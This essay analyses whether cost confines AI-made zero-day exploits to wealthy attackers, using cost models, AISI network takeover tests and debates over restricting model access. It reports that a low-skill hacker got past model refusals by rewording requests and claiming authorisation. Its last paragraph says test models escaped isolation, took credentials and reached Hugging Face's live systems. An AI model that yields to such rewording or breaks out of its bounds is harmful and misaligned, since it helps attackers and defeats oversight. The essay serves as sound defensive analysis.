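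### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Google warns that its review of zero-days used in 2025 covers only the exploitation it tracks, and that the total may change as investigators discover past incidents. Every zero-day in the review already had a patch. The count leaves out any exploits that are in use but that nobody has noticed.

Careless attackers are easier to find. The operators of exploit_agent left their server open, and the criminals in the May case left a model's explanations in their script. The frameworks in the NCSC's cases also leave many traces for defenders. If careful and careless attackers each carried out 100 attacks in a year, and investigators discovered 5% of the careful attacks and 50% of the careless ones, the public record would contain ten careless attacks for every careful one.

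Intelligence agencies are probably among the careful attackers. The exploits RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average before someone else published the flaw, so an agency's AI-made exploit from 2026 might not become public until the 2030s. The lack of confirmed state cases is therefore weak evidence that states don't have such exploits.

The record may also exaggerate AI's role. Security companies benefit from alarming reports, and an investigator who sees a very fast attack may mistake an ordinary script for an AI agent. The known cases are enough to show that some attackers outside government use AI to make exploits, but not what share of attacks involve AI or which attackers use it most.

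### From an exploit to an attack

Suppose a criminal has a full chain of exploits for PhotoBox, the invented picture app, and wants to extort money from a hospital. The criminal has to find out which of the hospital's employees use the app and get the doctored picture to one of them. The exploits then give the criminal control of that employee's phone, which is essential to the plan but only one step in it. The criminal still has to get from the phone into the hospital's network, reach the patient records, copy or lock them before anyone notices, and collect a ransom without the police tracing it to them.

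AI can help with the early steps of an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers ask models to map out large companies' suppliers and departments, especially finance, security and personnel departments. This lets them write more convincing messages to people with access to important systems. One attacker tried to identify the make and model of a particular person's computer, and asked the AI to find photographs of the person using it.

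Some attacks need fewer steps. A public website is already on the internet, so an attacker with a suitable exploit can easily reach it. Smart contracts are an extreme case, because exploiting one can transfer the money directly to the thief. In the simulation by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview therefore did almost everything a real robbery would require, apart from hiding the money afterwards. An attacker who wants a hospital's records has much more left to do once the exploit works.

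### Offline search and live search

Heelan, who ran the QuickJS experiment, distinguishes two kinds of search. In an *offline* search, such as most exploit writing, the attacker works on their own machines and a failed attempt wastes only tokens and time. In a *live* search, the attacker has to find at least part of the solution inside the victim's network, where one mistake can end the operation.

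Heelan puts four tasks in the second group:

- getting in with an exploit
- moving from one machine to others
- keeping access
- using the access to spy, for example by copying data out

An attacker can prepare for all of them, but nobody can know beforehand exactly what the network contains or who is watching it.

More attempts help in an offline search but can do harm in a live one. Suppose each action in a live search has a probability *d* of alerting the victim. The chance of completing *k* actions unnoticed is

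(1 − *d*)^*k*

If each action carries a 1% risk of being noticed, an attacker has a 37% chance of completing 100 actions unnoticed, but less than a 1% chance of completing 500. An agent that explores a network by trying everything would therefore usually fail if defenders respond to each alarm. However, the risk varies between actions, and many organisations don't respond to alarms quickly.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker cares about one particular victim. A criminal who attacks 1,000 organisations with the same tool, taking 100 actions in each, can expect to finish in about 370 of them. Being caught in the other 630 may not matter much, which would explain why attackers accept such noisy tools. Being caught this often is another reason for criminals to prefer N-days. They lose much less when a defender catches an N-day than when a defender catches a zero-day, because the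 defender can report the zero-day to the software's maker, who can then fix it for everyone.

Heelan thought the QuickJS results were weak evidence about the live stages of an attack, and suggested watching a similar but legitimate job, that of *site reliability engineers*, who keep large computer systems running. Like intruders, these engineers can't try things at random. One mistake might delete a company's main database. If companies start selling general-purpose models as full replacements for these engineers, the same models can probably do much of an intruder's work. When writing about the experiment, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job. Heelan also cited Anthropic's report that a Chinese hacking team had used Anthropic's models to coordinate attacks, which shows at least that attackers were trying to automate the live stages.

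### The Zero Energy test

AISI has since published more direct evidence. Its December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes tests on its hardest simulated company network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 had failed to take over. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded either, but both Astra models took over the network in every run they completed, without human help, and did original security research along the way.

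GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168, about what a top security researcher on $500,000 a year earns in 42 minutes. Model charges are therefore no longer a serious obstacle to moving through a network like this one, at least for someone who can use this model without its safeguards.

The test differed from a real attack in three ways:

- *The safeguards were off.* A member of the public who asked OpenAI's service for the same work would meet refusals and monitoring.
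- *There were no active defenders.* Nobody investigated alarms or threw the models out of the network.
- *The models had extra starting access.* Because of a mistake in the setup, they began with more access than AISI had intended.

The second difference matters most for the stages after the exploit. Nobody was there to respond, so a noisy mistake only slowed the models down a little. That was closer to an offline search than a real break-in would be, and the test didn't measure whether the models could stay unnoticed. Because the models had extra access, the result is also better evidence of what they can do once inside than of whether they can get in from outside.

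According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC still called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. That advice makes sense even if the models can't yet avoid detection, because many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

### Which stages still favour large organisations

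Attackers who will accept any victim no longer need many people to choose them. ITPro describes a criminal who planned, built and ran a campaign to steal large numbers of passwords in under six hours, using an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents. Google's researchers said one would usually expect that scale and speed from a larger group with more resources. The criminal also ran the agents on a hacked organisation's cloud machines. Stealing computing this way avoids the rental fee, and the cloud provider's records show the victim's name.

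Reaching a particular victim is harder. The May exploit needed passwords, and some military and industrial systems have no connection to the internet. An attacker may then need to bribe an employee or tamper with a delivery, and intelligence agencies have staff for such work. A model can write the message to the employee, but a person still has to do physical tasks such as carrying a USB stick into the building.

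A large organisation that knows what equipment the victim uses can also build a copy of the network and rehearse the attack until it works. This is fairly cheap for an ordinary office network, because one computer can simulate many others, but expensive for a power station, where the attacker may have to buy specialised equipment and hire engineers who understand it. The copy will never be exact, but it lets the attacker do some of the trial and error offline and so take fewer risky actions in the real network.

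Experienced groups probably still have an advantage in staying unnoticed for months, but this is the point with the least evidence. The frameworks seen so far are easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may not be if their developers make stealth a priority. Spies need to stay hidden far more than thieves do, because if a thief can copy the data in an hour, it may not matter that the victim notices the next morning.

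The last stage depends on what the attacker wants. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Ransomware gangs already know how to negotiate with victims and launder payments. A newcomer with the same exploit would have to learn this or share the profits with someone who has. Spies need people who can recognise the important documents among millions, although attackers already use models to summarise stolen data. Someone who wants to damage a physical plant has to know what its machines do and which safety systems would intervene. Controlling the plant's computers doesn't provide that knowledge, and an AI-made exploit doesn't reduce the cost of hiring engineers who have it.

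## Whether cost restricts the threat to well-resourced actors

Cost restricts the threat to well-resourced actors only if it is a *threshold*, meaning that an actor below some budget can do nothing. Cost could instead be a *scale*, so that everyone can do something and richer actors can do more, just as half the money for petrol still buys half the distance.

If a smaller budget only reduces what an attacker can do with AI-made zero-day exploits, then cost does not restrict the threat to well-resourced actors, even though the richest attackers remain the most dangerous. Defenders then face many weaker attackers as well as a few strong ones.

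### Money, skill and the ability of the model

The chance of finding a flaw seems to rise gradually with spending. Suppose, as before, that each run costs $20 and has one chance in 1,000 of finding a serious flaw. Someone who spends $60,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and someone who spends $1,000 still has a chance of about 5%. If 1,000 people spent $1,000 each, about 49 would succeed, though some would find the same flaw.

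Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues that security has become a matter of who spends more. In its April tests, AISI found that models kept making progress as it gave them more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. If that continues, a system's owner has to use more tokens looking for its flaws than attackers will. Breunig compares this to proof of work, which some cryptocurrencies use to reward whoever does the most computing. The argument doesn't depend on the exact price per attempt. Breunig's figure of $12,500 with Mythos Preview is probably far too high, since AISI later calculated about $85 for a run of the same length with Claude Opus 4.6.

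Heelan's view that tokens will replace hackers as the limit on an attacker's output leads to the same conclusion. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* puts the new price of elite attention at ε, an arbitrarily small amount. If that is right, attackers can afford to study software that was never worth a month of an expert's time.

The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, thinks proof of work is the wrong comparison because enough computing will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, while a model that keeps reading the same code eventually stops producing new ideas about it. After that, only a better model helps. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw combined a missing check, an arithmetic overflow and a piece of code that should have been unreachable. When antirez tried weaker models on it, they sometimes guessed at the missing check but did not work out how the three parts combined. His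 argument implies that *p* is zero for a weak model on a hard flaw, so the chance of success in *N* runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, stays at zero however many runs the attacker buys.

The ExploitGym results fit both views, since extra time helped Mythos Preview but hardly helped Opus 4.6. Spending more therefore helps only someone whose model is good enough for the target. Access to such a model is the more important threshold, along with access to someone who can guide the model when the target is among the best-defended software.

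### Four attackers

The following example compares four invented attackers over one year, starting in December 2026. It makes these assumptions:

- *Budgets.* A state agency spends $50 million a year on exploits. A ransomware group spends $5 million a year in all, including $1 million on exploits. Five people who can program have $50,000 between them and work unpaid. A lone novice has $1,000.
- *Weakly defended software.* A zero-day exploit for something like a website plugin costs $2,500 on average. That is the $25 Searchlight Cyber spent on WordPress, if one search in 100 succeeds. An exploit for a known flaw in Windows costs about the same.
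- *Browsers.* An attempt at a full chain for an up-to-date browser costs $50,000, about what XBOW's cost, and one attempt in five succeeds.
- *Access now.* A full chain takes a leading closed model and a skilled person, and only the state agency has both. Open-weight models are good enough for weakly defended software.
- *Access later.* Open-weight models have caught up when anyone can download one that is as good as GPT-6 Astra and needs little guidance. Costs stay the same.
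- *No trade and no arrests.* The attackers make all their own exploits, and nobody stops them.

Each column shows what an attacker gets by spending the whole budget on that kind of exploit.

| Attacker | Exploits for weakly defended software | Full browser chains now | Full browser chains after open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency, $50 million | 20,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Ransomware group, $1 million | 400 | 0 | 4 |
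| Five people, $50,000 | 20 | 0 | One chance in five of getting one |
| Lone novice, $1,000 | One chance in three of getting one | 0 | 0 |

The state agency will run out of useful flaws before it runs out of money. Its 200 chains would nearly equal the 207 exploits in RAND's study, which a private group took 14 years to collect, and there may not be that many separate ways into a few browsers. It would probably spend much of the budget on phones, military equipment and staff. Better open-weight models change little for an agency that already has privileged access to closed ones. The Next Web cites a report that about six Anthropic engineers are working inside the US National Security Agency to adapt Mythos, possibly for attacks on networks in China and Iran. Better open-weight models matter more to a small state without such access, which could start making exploits it previously had to buy.

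The ransomware group can already make more exploits for weakly defended software than it could use. The zero in the next column may be too low, because XBOW built its exploit chain with a model that anyone could pay for. With the right employee and a way past the model's safeguards, the group might make one or two of the exploits counted in that column. Once open-weight models catch up, it could expect to make about four a year without either.

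A group that can afford zero-day exploits may not want to use them. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers take the cheapest reliable route. They cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon, in which attackers got in through exploited vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, misused passwords in 22% and phishing in 16%. The group might also do better to sell an exploit chain than to use it. In 2024 the exploit buyer Crowdfense reportedly offered up to $3 million for a Chrome zero-day, 12 times the average cost of $250,000 assumed here. Even if exploits become cheaper to make, the richest buyers could therefore still get the best ones, until so many people make them that the price falls.

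The five people can attack small websites and home devices. Heelan was "almost certain" that even Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits for many routers and internet-connected cameras in less than a week. Such devices are very common, though most individual owners have little worth stealing. Once open-weight models catch up, the group can afford one attempt at a browser exploit chain. If the cost of an attempt then fell to a tenth, the group could expect two working chains a year.

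The novice can afford 40 searches at $25 each, which gives a 33% chance of at least one zero-day exploit. The novice is more likely to succeed with known flaws. Risky Biz describes a hacker of limited skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave only vague instructions and left the model to find exposed services, look for weaknesses and write the exploit code. The two models flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker got past this by rewording the request and insisting the work was authorised. None of the break-ins is known to have involved a zero-day, but they show that a beginner can already do serious harm.

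For weakly defended software, then, even the novice can already afford some exploits, and a larger budget buys more. For browsers, the main barrier is still access and skill more than money. Once open-weight models catch up, the barrier will be the $50,000 price of an attempt. That will exclude the novice but not the five people, and the state agency will still get 50 times as many exploit chains as the ransomware group.

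The success rate for browsers is the least certain number. If only one attempt in 50 worked, the state agency would get 20 chains, the ransomware group would have a one-in-three chance of getting any, and the five people would have a 2% chance. In theory, more money would still buy a better chance at any budget, but cost would come very close to excluding small groups.

### Whether restricting the strongest models still helps

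If access to a good model is the main barrier, developers partly decide who can attack by choosing who gets their models. Carlini and colleagues warned in April that attackers might gain the advantage at first if developers released such models carelessly. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare.

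Firefox shows what a head start can achieve. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs addressed in a single version, Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity.

The main objection is that a restricted programme helps only its members. In July, antirez pointed out that open-source maintainers outside these programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while determined attackers may get access anyway or train an open-weight model further. A single insider could also leak a closed model, since its weights are only a few terabytes. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, but concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

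This is a good argument for giving more defenders access, but it doesn't follow that developers should publish the weights. Pesoli and colleagues describe how OpenAI expanded vetted access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In November the company added GPT‑6 Cyber, a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but the defence could take years. That comparison fits browsers poorly, because they can receive a fix within days, but it is more apt for hospital equipment that nobody updates.

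In June, Tom Uren of Risky Biz wrote in Lawfare that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He argued that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models and that stricter safeguards on those models would achieve little. He wants governments to concentrate on securing their systems and to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Less than six months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Most of Uren's forecast has come true, although running K3.1 Pro privately takes a server that costs about $480,000.

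Uren's view has a historical precedent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recalls that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. It had largely given up by 2000, after the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. But a competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description, while only a few companies can train a leading AI model. Governments can influence whether those companies publish the weights of future models, though they can't recall weights that are already public.

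Restricting access has therefore failed to contain the abilities of Mythos 5, but it still works for those of GPT-6 Astra. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. As long as developers keep their strongest weights private, each new generation of models gives defenders another few months.

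The value of those months depends on what would have happened without them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, with more attacks but no new kind of disaster. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

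A month is too short to show much, since a careful attacker's exploit can stay hidden for years. Lambert also cites an Epoch AI experiment that used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. The experiment concerned the *patch gap*, the delay between a fix and its arrival on users' machines, so the flaws may have been N-days. By the end of October, after a wave of serious disclosures that some called "Black October", Lambert still largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it.

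### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Pesoli and colleagues complain that headlines emphasise what models can do and rarely examine costs and incentives. They expect defenders' capacity to check and fix flaws to become the bottleneck. In early 2026 Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for two weeks and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues say that every report described a real bug, but Mozilla counted only 22 as vulnerabilities. If an expert took between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, the checking would cost $5,600 to $56,000 before anyone wrote, tested and released fixes. Mozilla can pay for this work, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers working in their spare time.

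A simple calculation shows why this capacity matters. Suppose a program has *n* flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*. Defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws they find before anyone can exploit them. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of flaws left for attackers to use is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

Better models raise *p* for both sides. The table shows the result for a program with 20 flaws.

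| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix 80% | Defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

If defenders fix everything they find, better models help attackers at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found a similar pattern when both sides increase their investment. But if defenders fix only half or less of what they find, attackers keep gaining as models improve. The calculation is too pessimistic if both sides use similar models, because they will tend to find the same flaws, and each fix is more likely to remove one that an attacker has also found.

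Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run. When *fuzzers*, tools that feed programs random input to find crashes, first became widely used, people worried that they would benefit attackers. Attackers did use them, but fuzzing is now a standard way to protect important software. Models could similarly check new code before anyone runs it. Unlike outside attackers, defenders also have complete test systems and the authority to change the code.

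The most serious objection to this optimism is that some organisations won't benefit. Blank gives the example of a small-town electricity cooperative in *Anthropic Mythos*, and expects many such systems to stay unpatched for years. For them *f* is close to zero, even if the software's maker fixed the flaw long ago. The number of flaws may also grow. Murphy and Stone cite Andrew Lohn's prediction that AI will create more products, and more complex ones, for defenders to protect, although it may also help people design safer software.

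Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that there is no single balance between attack and defence. They draw on Rebecca Slayton's 2017 argument that the balance depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its skills. A bank with its own security team may become safer while a small hospital becomes less safe. Cost may therefore be a more reliable limit on who can defend themselves than on who can attack.

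Attackers' costs still matter because defenders can raise them without finding every flaw. Mozilla's engineers noticed that models repeatedly tried to escape Firefox's protections in one particular way and failed, because an earlier change to the browser's design had closed that route. Such a change can block attacks that use flaws nobody has found yet, so it puts less strain on the people who check bug reports.

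Direct tests of attack against defence are rare. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents that attacked and defended computers in 15-minute contests. It found no statistically significant difference between the two sides' success rates when the defending agents also had to keep their services running. This counts against the idea that attackers always have the advantage, but the contests used older models and were much shorter than a real attack, which can take weeks.

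Defenders also need more reliable tools than attackers, who can use a tool that often fails. A hospital, for example, can't install an automatic repair system that might shut down its intensive care unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes it hard for critical services to adopt them.

### Deterrence and catastrophic risk

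If high costs limited AI-made zero-days to states, defenders would face fewer opponents, but ones that could do more damage. Governments can deter a state by threatening its trade, officials or networks if they can identify it as the attacker. A small group has less to lose from sanctions and may be harder to find. Police can still arrest its members, particularly careless ones. The hacker who broke into 14 companies, for example, had edited a CV on a computer used to launch the attacks.

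Experts disagree about which kind of attacker is more dangerous. Amodei is most worried that authoritarian governments will gain permanent military superiority through AI, and ranks misuse by others second. Antirez thinks a few individuals are the greater danger, because a government needs many people to agree before it does something terrible. Antirez gives the example of an engineered virus, but the argument is weaker for software, where an attacker who wants to do enormous damage usually needs far more than one exploit.

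Additional attackers raise the risk of a catastrophe only if they can cause one. Suppose ten states could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one catastrophe that year is about 10%. Adding 1,000 small groups, each with a 0.1% chance, would raise it to about 67%. But if none of the small groups could cause a catastrophe, the risk would stay at about 10%, even if they attacked many hospitals. Cost could therefore limit who can cause a catastrophe even if it doesn't limit who can carry out ordinary attacks.

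Small groups may be able to do more damage than their size suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a 2022 ransomware campaign that led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. They also describe attackers who plant malicious code in public software collections, where AI coding agents pick it up and spread it into other programs. An attack that spreads by itself doesn't need a large staff. It is also hard to control, which would deter a spy or an extortionist more than someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible.

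Restricting these models to rich organisations doesn't prevent accidents either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test it believed was isolated. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who weakened the safeguards without isolating the test properly. Threats of retaliation can't deter an attack that nobody intended, though the prospect of paying for the damage might make developers more careful.
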